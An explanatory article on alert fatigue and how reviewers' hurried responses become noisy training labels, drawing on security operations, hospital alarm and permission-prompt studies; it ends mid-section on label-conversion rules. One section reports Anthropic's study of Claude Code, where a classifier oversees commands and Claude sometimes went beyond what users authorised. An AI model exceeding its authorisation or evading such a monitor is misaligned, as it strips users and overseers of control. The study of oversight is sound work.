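# Human labelling reliability and alert fatigue in AI retraining loops

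## From alert to label to retrained model

In a retraining loop, an automated detector sends alerts to people, a database stores their responses, and engineers use those responses to train the detector's next version. An alert is a signal that a person should look at something. The person who responds, such as a nurse, a security analyst or a software developer, is called a reviewer. The reviewer's stored response is attached to the case as a label, and the model learns from these labels what to flag.

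Reviewers' labels cost almost nothing extra because they are a by-product of the job, whereas an organisation has to pay annotators for every hour they spend labelling data. But reviewers work to clear a queue. If their responses get worse as alerts pile up, the errors enter the training data and affect the retrained detector, which determines which alerts people see later.

### A security alert queue

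A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Suppose a payroll server begins sending files to an outside address at three in the morning. The detector gives the event a suspicion score of 0.91 out of 1, which is above the threshold of 0.80, so it raises an alert. An analyst opens the alert and can either close it or escalate it to a more senior colleague. She sees that the transfer came from the account that runs the nightly backup, so she closes the alert. The ticketing system stores the label "benign" with the event. Some weeks later, engineers retrain the model on the stored decisions, and the new version gives such transfers a lower score, perhaps below the threshold.

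If the transfer really was a backup, the loop has worked as intended. But if an intruder had taken over the backup account, the analyst's click looks the same in the database, and the retrained model is worse at catching that kind of theft. The mistake is likely to go unnoticed. A senior colleague reviews escalated alerts, but *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that closed alerts may receive no further review. Once similar events score below the threshold, they become suppressed alerts, which nobody sees, so nobody creates the label that could correct the error.

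*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, describes training on analysts' triage decisions as a common way to build alert filters. The model typically takes analysts' past decisions as inputs too, so a bad habit can enter through both the labels and the inputs. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a system called AACT, which imitates analysts' actions to close benign alerts automatically.

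*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a complete loop, using alerts from a large company's SOC. The system is a language-model agent that follows a written document of triage rules. It drafts and revises that document by studying 100 past alerts of a given type, together with the analysts' decisions to dismiss or escalate them. No model weights change, but the system depends on human labels just as a retrained model would. After deployment, a sample of the alerts that the agent closed by itself is checked for missed threats. A missed threat or a significant fall in accuracy triggers a rebuild from the latest decision records. The system drops older records on the ground that the company's standards have changed, so if analysts labelled alerts poorly in the recent period, the new rules will be based on those labels.

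### Why most alerts are false

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector or a person identifies as true. A detector that flags 99 of 100 attacks has a sensitivity of 99%. Specificity is the share of false cases identified as false. If the detector flags 10 of 1,000 ordinary logins, its specificity is 99% and its false positive rate is 1%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are true. If 3 of 1,000 emails are phishing messages, the base rate is 0.3%.

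Now let the SOC's detector score 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are harmful, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 99 true alerts. It also raises an alert on 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which comes to 9,999 false ones. The queue holds 10,098 alerts, and about 1% of them are true. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer directly:

P(harmful | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

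Better sensitivity hardly helps. A detector that caught all 100 harmful events would still produce a queue in which 1% of the alerts were true. The false positive rate governs the result, because it applies to a population ten thousand times larger than the harmful one. With everything else held fixed, the queue changes like this:

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts (rounded) | Share of alerts that are true |
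|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Axelsson (1999) brought the argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small installation producing a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each touch ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he wrote that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. He had no measurements to support that belief, and he left open how low a share of true alarms a security officer would tolerate. His arithmetic has held up well. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed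 115 million alerts from one research centre's SOC and could tie only 0.01% of them to successful attacks.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected conflicting published formulas for "false alarm rate". Some divide false alerts by all harmless events, which gives 1% for the detector above, while others divide by all alerts, which gives 99%. He also objects to plain accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly. The detector is 99% accurate by this measure, but a detector that never raised an alert would score higher, at 99.99%.

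Erbacher assumes one analyst can handle 12 alerts an hour. If the million events are a single day's traffic, clearing the queue would take about 840 hours, or 105 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A much smaller team would have to skip or skim most of the alerts from the first morning, before fatigue sets in.

### What counts as alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, as it affects training data, is a decline in the quality or frequency of responses caused by exposure to many alerts, especially false ones. The term has no agreed definition. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications on hospital alarms and found that many offered only loose descriptions or no definition. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a behavioural definition, in which doctors respond less to a type of alert the more they see it. *The effect of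 ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* describes a mental state that can lead people to override relevant alerts "unjustifiably" along with irrelevant ones. For a retraining loop, the behaviour matters more than the mental state because the database stores only responses, but it still matters whether an override was justified.

Tiredness from lack of sleep differs from fatigue caused by demanding work, though the two often occur together on a night shift. Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, tried to distinguish such conditions in volunteers who were mostly police officers, firefighters and soldiers. In one experiment, 40 people did easy and hard versions of three computer tasks. In the other, 27 people did the tasks before bed and again after about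 two hours' sleep. Harder tasks worsened performance and raised reported workload and fatigue. Short sleep mainly raised drowsiness and mind wandering, with smaller effects on performance that varied by task. The short-sleep session always came second, so practice may have hidden some of the decline in performance. The results support a distinction between the effects of demanding tasks and short sleep, but neither experiment used a queue of alerts.

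Boredom comes from too little demand, and a quiet queue can cause it even when there are no false alerts. *HRV-Based Multimodal Physiological Signal Monitoring Using Wearable Biosensors in Human–Computer Interaction* interviewed people who had played strategy games, and 19 of them, just over half, said the easy, repetitive tasks had left them bored, drowsy or fatigued. People evidently use the word "fatigue" for several things. *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue* asked about mental fatigue, sleepiness and boredom separately, but on average all three rose over its fatiguing tasks.

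Alert fatigue is hardest to distinguish from a reasonable choice to ignore a poor detector. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to figures cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, which adds that the overrides are often justified. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One said that the alerts at their hospital were too ineffective to rely on, and that fatigue was therefore not involved. Others dismissed familiar alerts within moments and felt they had recognised them correctly. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times alone are not enough to measure alert fatigue. By contrast, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing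 patterns* (2026) treats a raised override rate as part of alert fatigue.

Newton and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least for labels. An analyst who closes 9,999 false alerts at a glance and still catches the 99 true ones has an override rate of 99% and has made no errors. Fatigue would show as a fall in her sensitivity, meaning that she now closes true alerts she would have escalated when fresh. Even that sign is imperfect, because a reviewer who has learnt from exposure that a detector is poor may reasonably decide to accept a few misses to save time. Those misses produce wrong labels, just as misses from fatigue do.

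### Wrong labels and agreeing reviewers

Label noise means errors in the labels used for training or testing. Suppose the SOC's reviewers escalate 90 of the 99 true alerts and close nine, and close 9,499 of the 9,999 false alerts and escalate 500. The stored labels then contain 509 errors in 10,098, a noise rate of 5%. But 500 of the 590 "escalate" labels are wrong, because false alerts far outnumber true ones. The same base-rate effect made most of the detector's alerts false.

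Even careful labelling can produce noisy labels. At the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied, 49% of alerts were benign triggers, meaning that the detector correctly matched a rule but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity, such as running an outdated version of Java that a legacy system still needs. Another 27% were attacks that failed. Yang and colleagues regard both groups as noise in the labels for any model meant to find successful attacks, since neither "malicious" nor "benign" describes them well.

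When the correct labels are unknown, researchers often report how much two annotators agree. Raw agreement overstates their reliability, because two people who close nearly every alert will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two annotators review the same 100 alerts and each escalates ten, with five in common. They agree on those five and on 85 closures, which is 90%. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, about 0.44. By comparison, Ndichu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for their own screening of titles and abstracts. But a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two reviewers who make the same mistakes will also agree.

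### Measuring a decline

Ndichu and colleagues give the decline a formula. Let Q(t) be an analyst's accuracy after time t on shift. The loss of decision quality is then

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

An analyst who is right on 96% of alerts at the start and 88% after six hours has lost eight percentage points. In their account, alert fatigue emerges when this loss exceeds what a site will tolerate, when too many alerts go without a decision, or when analysts call too many benign alerts malicious. They give the formula but no measured curve. As evidence of the decline, they cite practitioner reports and the perceptions of SOC staff that Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic gathered through a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21. This testimony makes a decline plausible but doesn't establish its size.

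The formula is also misleading when true alerts are rare. The reviewers in the noise example have an accuracy of 95%. If they later give up and close every alert unread, they are right about all 9,999 false ones, and their accuracy rises to 99%. ΔQ is then minus four points, an apparent improvement, even though they miss every attack, so sensitivity and specificity need separate curves. The start of a shift may also be a poor baseline, because some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed reported more alert fatigue at the very start, when they did not yet know enough to respond. Hours awake also increase with time on shift, so a fall in Q(t) alone does not show that alerts caused it.

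Any version of the measure needs a source of truth independent of the reviewer. In a retraining loop the stored label is the reviewer's own response, so an analyst checked against her own decisions is always 100% accurate, however tired she is. Evaluating the model can involve the same circularity. Chen and colleagues require their agent to escalate every threat in the set it learns from, but they say their labels reflect one company's working decisions, not a universal ground truth. A threat that an analyst wrongly dismissed counts as benign in that test, so the agent can dismiss it too and keep a perfect score. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares triage models on 74,909 analyst-labelled alerts with a strict split between earlier and later data. The split keeps information about the future out of training, but it does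 not correct labels that were wrong when analysts assigned them.

Yang and colleagues had a better source. They matched alerts to forensic reports, which the SOC's analysts wrote after collecting logs and disk images and establishing that an attacker had got in or done damage. Those findings do not depend on what analysts decided during triage. However, an investigation took 53 days on average, and only 11 confirmed attacks fell within the four years of alert data, four of which could not be detected from the network alerts at all. Eleven attacks are far too few to plot accuracy by hour of shift, and they include only intrusions that were eventually discovered.

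Alert fatigue damages a retrained model only if three things happen, and researchers can test each separately. First, exposure to many alerts must make reviewers miss more true cases. Second, those misses must enter the training data and stay uncorrected. Third, a detector trained on that data must perform worse on real cases, including those it no longer shows to anyone.

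## Why people respond less well to repeated alerts

Five mechanisms could make people miss more true alerts as they see more alerts overall: habituation to a repeated signal, loss of trust in a detector that is often wrong, overload, loss of vigilance with time on task, and the tendency to miss things that rarely appear. A long, repetitive queue of almost entirely false alerts can cause all five at once. Telling them apart matters because they call for different remedies. Changing an alert's colour and sound might help a nurse who has stopped noticing it, but would do little for one who has correctly learnt that it is usually wrong.

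### What each mechanism predicts

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. Medical researchers often call it desensitisation. If people habituate to an alert, they should respond most often when it is new and less often with each exposure, even if it is accurate. Changing the signal should restore the response.

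People's trust in an alert depends on its past accuracy. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) describes earlier laboratory studies in which people told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to roughly that share of alarms, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. Suppose one alert in ten is true and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from the others. A reviewer who opens a random tenth of the alerts will find only a tenth of the true ones. She would do better to open every alert if misses do serious harm, or none if they do little. But if the screen does contain useful evidence, she could open a tenth of the alerts and find every true one. A reviewer whose response rate matches the detector's accuracy may therefore be performing very badly or very well.

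Overload occurs when more information arrives than a person has the time or attention to sort. It depends on how many alerts come at once and how hard each is to judge, so it can affect how a reviewer responds even to an alert they have never seen before. Loss of vigilance depends on how long someone has been watching without a break, and it can occur even when the alerts are few and accurate.

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are not tired. Layman and Roden cite a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. The effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

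| Mechanism | Responses should worsen with | Responses should recover after |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Exposures to the same signal | A change in the signal |
| Lower trust | False alerts from that detector | A run of accurate alerts |
| Overload | Alerts and other demands arriving together | A fall in those demands |
| Loss of vigilance | Unbroken time on task | Rest |
| Rare targets | A falling share of true cases | More frequent true cases |

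The mechanisms may also produce different errors. A reviewer who distrusts a detector, or who rarely sees a true alert, is likely to demand stronger evidence before escalating. This lowers her sensitivity but may raise her specificity, because she also escalates fewer false alerts. Overload and lost vigilance should make her worse at telling true alerts from false ones, which can lower both.

Definitions of alert fatigue often combine different mechanisms. Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, define it as desensitisation that leads staff to distrust or ignore alarms, and then say that the alarm burden reduces vigilance. Desensitisation, distrust and reduced vigilance are three separate explanations, and a slow response to an alarm would fit any of them.

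### Overload and desensitisation in clinicians' records

Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two competing explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records, from January 2010 to June 2013, contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to give a flu vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers calculated the share of alerts each clinician accepted.

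No validated measure of overload existed for such records, so the team devised its own. It measured the amount of work by the number of patients and visits per year, and the complexity of that work by the number of alerts per visit and the number of illnesses patients had. As a proxy for uninformative alerts, the team counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

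Workload made no detectable difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. Clinicians with more patients than the median accepted 20.7% of reminders, and the others accepted 21.7%. But clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8%, against 26.7% for the others. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative reduction in the acceptance rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% relative reduction. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would therefore be expected to accept 14% with one more reminder per visit. Drug warnings showed a similar but weaker pattern, perhaps because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further.

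Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple account of overload. Their acceptance rate nearly doubled with each additional warning. Ancker and colleagues suspected that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of medicines they took, explained the result.

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking how 46 clinicians responded to six newly introduced reminders. If the clinicians had become habituated, acceptance would have peaked early and then declined. Only a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 followed this pattern, and its acceptance probably fell because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. The researchers concluded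 that the data did not support desensitisation.

The six new reminders were a weak test of alert fatigue. The clinicians already received a median of more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the new ones arrived. In that case, acceptance of a new reminder would start low and stay low, with no peak to observe. According to the paper, this heavy exposure could have hidden both overload and desensitisation.

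The evidence for overload doesn't rule out other explanations. Repeated reminders take time to dismiss, but clinicians also learn from them that reminders seldom contain anything new, so lower trust would produce the same result. Cause and effect may also run the other way. If a doctor dismisses a vaccine reminder, it may appear again at the next visit because the patient still hasn't had the vaccine. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more of them, and more repeats, without any overload. The study compared different clinicians, so it can't show whether the same doctor accepts fewer reminders on a heavy day than on a light one.

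The researchers also did not judge which overrides were mistakes. They cite a smaller study in which experts reviewed patients' charts to find inappropriate overrides of drug interaction warnings. The only factor linked to those overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This result is more relevant to labelling than an acceptance rate, and it supports overload or distraction as an explanation more than a gradual decline in people's response to a single repeated alert.

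If overload were the main problem, removing alerts should help. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* tested the effect of removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month from a medical records system. In its survey, 81% of doctors reported feeling overwhelmed by the number of alerts, and 55% admitted dismissing some unread. The removal did not significantly change what doctors prescribed, but this is only weak evidence against overload. The removed alerts may never have influenced prescriptions, and doctors could have started reading the remaining ones more carefully without any visible change in their overall prescribing.

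### A decline over 36 weeks

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, studied 178 doctors whose electronic health record (EHR) system alerted them to patients who might qualify for a clinical trial. Response rates fell by 2.7% in each successive period but were still between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks.

Accounts of the trial disagree about whether the response rate fell by 2.7% every week or every two weeks. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives two weeks and a starting response rate of about 50%, while Ancker and colleagues describe a weekly decline. The two-week figure fits the other numbers better. Eighteen successive reductions of 2.7% would lower a 50% response rate to about 31%, but 36 would lower it to 19%, well below the reported range.

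According to Fierce Healthcare, the doctors received 907 alerts in total. That is about five each over eight months, so these alerts alone can hardly have overloaded anyone. Habituation could explain the decline, although five exposures are few. The doctors could also have learnt that the alerts seldom identified a suitable patient, or they may have run out of patients to consider. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that referrals to the trial fell faster than responses. Doctors who still answered were therefore referring fewer of their patients, which fits a shrinking pool of candidates at least as well as fatigue.

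Embi and Leonard randomly assigned doctors to receive the alerts, but the decline is a trend within the group that received them, so the random assignment doesn't separate habituation from anything else that changed during those 36 weeks. The result is still evidence against the idea that responses never decline with exposure, and it shows how slow the decline can be.

### Nurses' response times on video

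Hospital monitors are a harder test because a late response could be fatal. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues used up to six cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital to record 36 nurses for 210 hours. They measured how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present.

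The team called an alarm actionable if it was valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. Research assistants judged the alarms from the recordings and a physician checked their judgements, so the study didn't rely on the nurses' responses as the truth. By this standard, 87% of clinical alarms in the intensive care unit and 99% in the general ward were non-actionable. The table gives response times in minutes, grouped by the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The modelled times come from a statistical model fitted to the recorded ones.

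| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, median | Ward, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

The ward's median response time fell in the highest group, but the modelled time rose because some responses in that group were extremely slow. Nurses answered three quarters of those alarms within about 58 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the lowest group. The highest group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms.

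Bonafide and colleagues had too small a sample to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. They also counted alarms from one patient at a time, and those alarms give the nurse information about that patient. If a child's sensor has slipped off 40 times, a nurse has good reason to finish what she is doing before checking the next alarm.

Bonafide's group then ran a larger study that did adjust for such factors, recording 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The association in the first study may therefore have come from differences in workload or between patients.

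The journalist Livernois reports in *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* that nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with more. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift. Workload and lost vigilance could both contribute to these results, though other things also change over a shift.

Nurses also responded faster to alarms they expected to be serious. Healio reports response times of 1.2 minutes for lethal heart rhythm alarms and 10.4 minutes for others. If a child had already had an alarm that required treatment, nurses responded in about half the usual time. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, so the long delays were mostly for alarms that didn't need a nurse. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the study took place, says nurses reached the actionable ones in under a minute on average.

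Bonafide and colleagues suggested that years of exposure to alarms might matter more than exposure in the previous two hours. Nurses with a year's experience or less responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 for more experienced nurses. But new nurses may hurry because they can't yet tell which alarms are urgent. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports descriptions of this from 27 intensive care nurses in southwest China. Some newcomers stopped whatever they were doing to answer any alarm, while others didn't notice one sounding beside them. With experience, nurses got better at recognising alarms and ranking their urgency. Some later described growing "immune" to the sound, and one had seen colleagues switch off blood pressure monitoring to prevent its alarms.

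Zhu and colleagues identify overload as the immediate trigger of alarm fatigue. But they chose a theory of cognitive load as their framework before the interviews, so the finding doesn't independently test that theory. The interviews are more useful as evidence that nurses' performance need not decline steadily from their first day.

### False alerts in a controlled experiment

Hospital records rarely show which responses were wrong. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, built a web application and 73 simulated security alerts to give researchers alerts with known answers. Each alert reported logins to one account from two cities, too close together in time for the person to have travelled between them. Some were signs of a stolen password, while others had an innocent explanation, such as a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country. A written guide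 gave participants typical travel times and advice on judging the evidence.

The researchers then gave 50 of these alerts to each participant in a controlled experiment. Half the alerts were false for one group of 25 people, and 86% were false for the other group of 26. Most participants came from computing mailing lists and security courses at one university. Participants escalated or dismissed each alert without being told whether they were right or how accurate the detector was.

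| Measure | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, mean | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sensitivity, median | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of escalations that were right, median | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Share of all decisions that were right, mean | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Seconds per alert, mean | 15.6 | 21.4 |

The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant. But the second group had only seven true alerts, so missing one lowered a participant's sensitivity by 14 percentage points. The experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate decline.

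The base rate of true alerts explains nearly all of the fall in the share of correct escalations, which Layman and Roden treat as evidence that false alerts harm analysts' performance. The average scores imply a specificity of about 72% in the group with fewer false alerts and 77% in the group with more. With the first group's sensitivity and specificity, people working through the second group's queue would have escalated about 5.5 true alerts and 12 false ones, so only 31% of their escalations would have been correct, close to the observed 33%. Participants in the second group escalated more false alerts because they had more of them to judge, and there is no sign that they judged them less carefully. They also spent longer on each one, whereas reviewers who had given up would presumably have gone faster.

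The participants reported no more workload or frustration with 86% false alerts than with 50%. All of them finished within an hour, which leaves little time for vigilance to fade. Average decision times fell during the session, but that could reflect practice or fatigue. The experiment therefore shows little about long exposure. Its queue also had a much higher share of true alerts than many real ones, and Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment suggests that the rarity of true cases may do the most harm when they make up only about 1% of the total.

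Lack of practice can also look like fatigue. Layman and Roden describe a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, who trained people on sets of alerts in which either 52% or 12% were true, then tested everyone on a set in which 32% were true. People trained on more true alerts caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer who rarely sees an attack may never learn to recognise one, and rest would not fix that.

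Some alerts were also much harder than others. Roden and Layman found that, in the group with 86% false alerts, the share of participants who judged an alert correctly ranged from 16% to 100%. The difficult ones included trips within Europe with barely possible travel times. If hard cases happen to arrive late in a session, accuracy will fall even if the reviewer is just as attentive as before. The experiment avoided this problem by randomizing the order of alerts for each participant, but alerts in a working queue arrive in the order events occur.

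### Anthropic's permission-prompt study

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Its programming assistant, Claude Code, can run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode it asks permission before many of them, so each prompt is a kind of alert. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) explains why the company decided to replace most of these prompts with a classifier, a model that judges whether to allow or block each command.

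An outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

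The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many each side caught alone, and subtraction gives the remaining cells:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, so they would have added little as a second check. These figures cover only dangerous commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic reported in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that its classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 commands from employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic also warned that the classifier was no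 replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Because the correct answers were known, these figures measure a decline in sensitivity, which is the danger alert fatigue poses to a retraining loop.

But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The groups should be comparable if the study assigned the timing of that command at random, but Anthropic doesn't say that it did. If it didn't, the late group could have contained more careless people from the start, because someone who approves prompts without reading them may get through more of them in a session. The catch rate would then fall even if no individual became less careful. Anthropic also doesn't give the size of either group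 or a margin of error.

Even if exposure caused the whole decline, it would explain only about 4% of the misses. At the early rate of 17%, the 1,053 testers would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, which would have prevented roughly 36 of the 910 misses. Testers were already missing most dangerous commands early in the session. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or failed to recognise the danger. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, could also have contributed, because approving a prompt meant accepting what Claude proposed.

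The setting could also have lowered the catch rate. The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they would at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was justifying a product change. The vendor's records and the simple outcome measure offer some protection against bias, but no independent group has repeated the study yet.

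Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, and reasons that such a high rate suggests many people approve by reflex. But a high approval rate, like a high override rate, can be correct when most cases are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, and a user who approved 97% would be refusing far more than safety required.

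Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything the software shows them. The contrast with command prompts fits habituation and overload, since plans are probably less frequent and easier to read than individual commands. But it could also appear if users reviewed both with equal care, because people have more reasons to reject a plan. A safe plan may still solve the wrong problem or use a method that the user dislikes.

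Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using another model to grade the harm. A severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks might explain part of the gap.

Anthropic does not say that it used approvals as training labels, so the study is evidence about people's responses only.

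### Which mechanisms the data can tell apart

The evidence most clearly separates the effect of total workload from that of several alerts arriving together. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of yearly patients or visits, but a large association between more reminders per visit and poorer responses. Their data don't show whether the extra reminders overloaded clinicians or led them to expect little from the next one. The results for new reminders are weak evidence against habituation to individual alerts, but it remains possible given the decline that Embi and Leonard found.

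The effects of distrust and rarity are especially hard to separate in a queue that contains only alerts. If 1% of alerts are true, 99% are false, so changing one figure changes the other. An experiment could separate the two effects by mixing alerts with unflagged cases, then varying the detector's accuracy while keeping true cases equally common overall. Layman and Roden's participants saw only alerts, so their two groups differed in both the detector's accuracy and how common true cases were.

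Anthropic's result is compatible with every mechanism in the table. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had seen many similar messages, had probably found almost all of them harmless, and had been working for a while on a task that competed for attention. A stronger study would give each person several dangerous commands at random points, let some people rest partway through, and change how the prompt looks for others. Lost vigilance would be the likelier explanation if responses improved after rest, and habituation if they improved after the redesign.

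The best-supported finding across these studies is that people respond selectively, based on whether they expect an alert to be worth acting on. Nurses responded quickly to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and more slowly to others. This saves effort when the expectation is right, but a rare true alert from a source with a poor record is likely to get a late response or none. If expectation drives the misses, label errors will cluster in the alert types reviewers trust least, even at the start of a shift, whereas if lost vigilance is the cause, they will cluster late in long sessions and affect every type of alert.

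## How a response to an alert becomes a training label

The rule that converts a reviewer's response into a label determines whether her misses reach the training data and how much of the difference between careful and hurried work shows in the record. Engineers choose that rule, often when they design the ticketing form.

### Five conversion rules

The simplest rule is to use the reviewer's explicit verdict as the label. Suppose an intruder logs in to a finance manager's account from a new country and triggers an alert. A careful analyst phones the manager, learns that she is at her desk, and marks the alert "malicious". A hurried analyst assumes that she is travelling and marks it "benign", so the database now labels a real intrusion as benign. If the manager really had been travelling, both analysts would have marked the alert "benign", and the label would not show that only one had checked.

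A closing code adds a reason to the verdict. The data set behind *CORTEX* has four codes for alerts that need no action: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed detection rule, faulty data, and "undetermined" for insufficient evidence. A careful analyst who can't reach the manager chooses "undetermined". If a hurried analyst instead picks the first plausible code, such as "flawed detection rule", engineers may trust it and weaken a rule that was working. Even "undetermined" can become a wrong label, because all four codes belong to a broader "non-actionable" class, and a model trained on the broad classes learns to treat unresolved alerts as harmless. The *CORTEX* data also include analysts' database queries and intermediate reasoning, which could help engineers find alerts that someone closed without looking anything up.

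An override is a reviewer's rejection of the machine's recommendation. If a prescribing system warns that two drugs interact and the doctor prescribes both anyway, an engineer might label the warning false. But the doctor may have accepted the warning and prescribed both because she planned to monitor the patient's blood, or she may have been in a hurry and not read it. Both overrides leave the same entry, and the engineer would mislabel a correct warning either way. Requiring doctors to give a reason would distinguish these cases only if hurried doctors didn't choose a stock phrase.

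Some systems label an alert "false" and use it as a negative training example if nobody acts on it before a deadline. This gives the same label to alerts that a reviewer examined and found nothing in and alerts that nobody opened. Suppose the team has time to open 2,000 alerts, chosen at random, from the queue of 10,098 that contains 99 true ones. It will see about 20 true alerts. Even if it judges all of those correctly, the rule will label the remaining true alerts, roughly 79, as false. Storing "ignored" separately from "rejected", as in the data for ConceptRM, a data-cleaning method, avoids this particular error.

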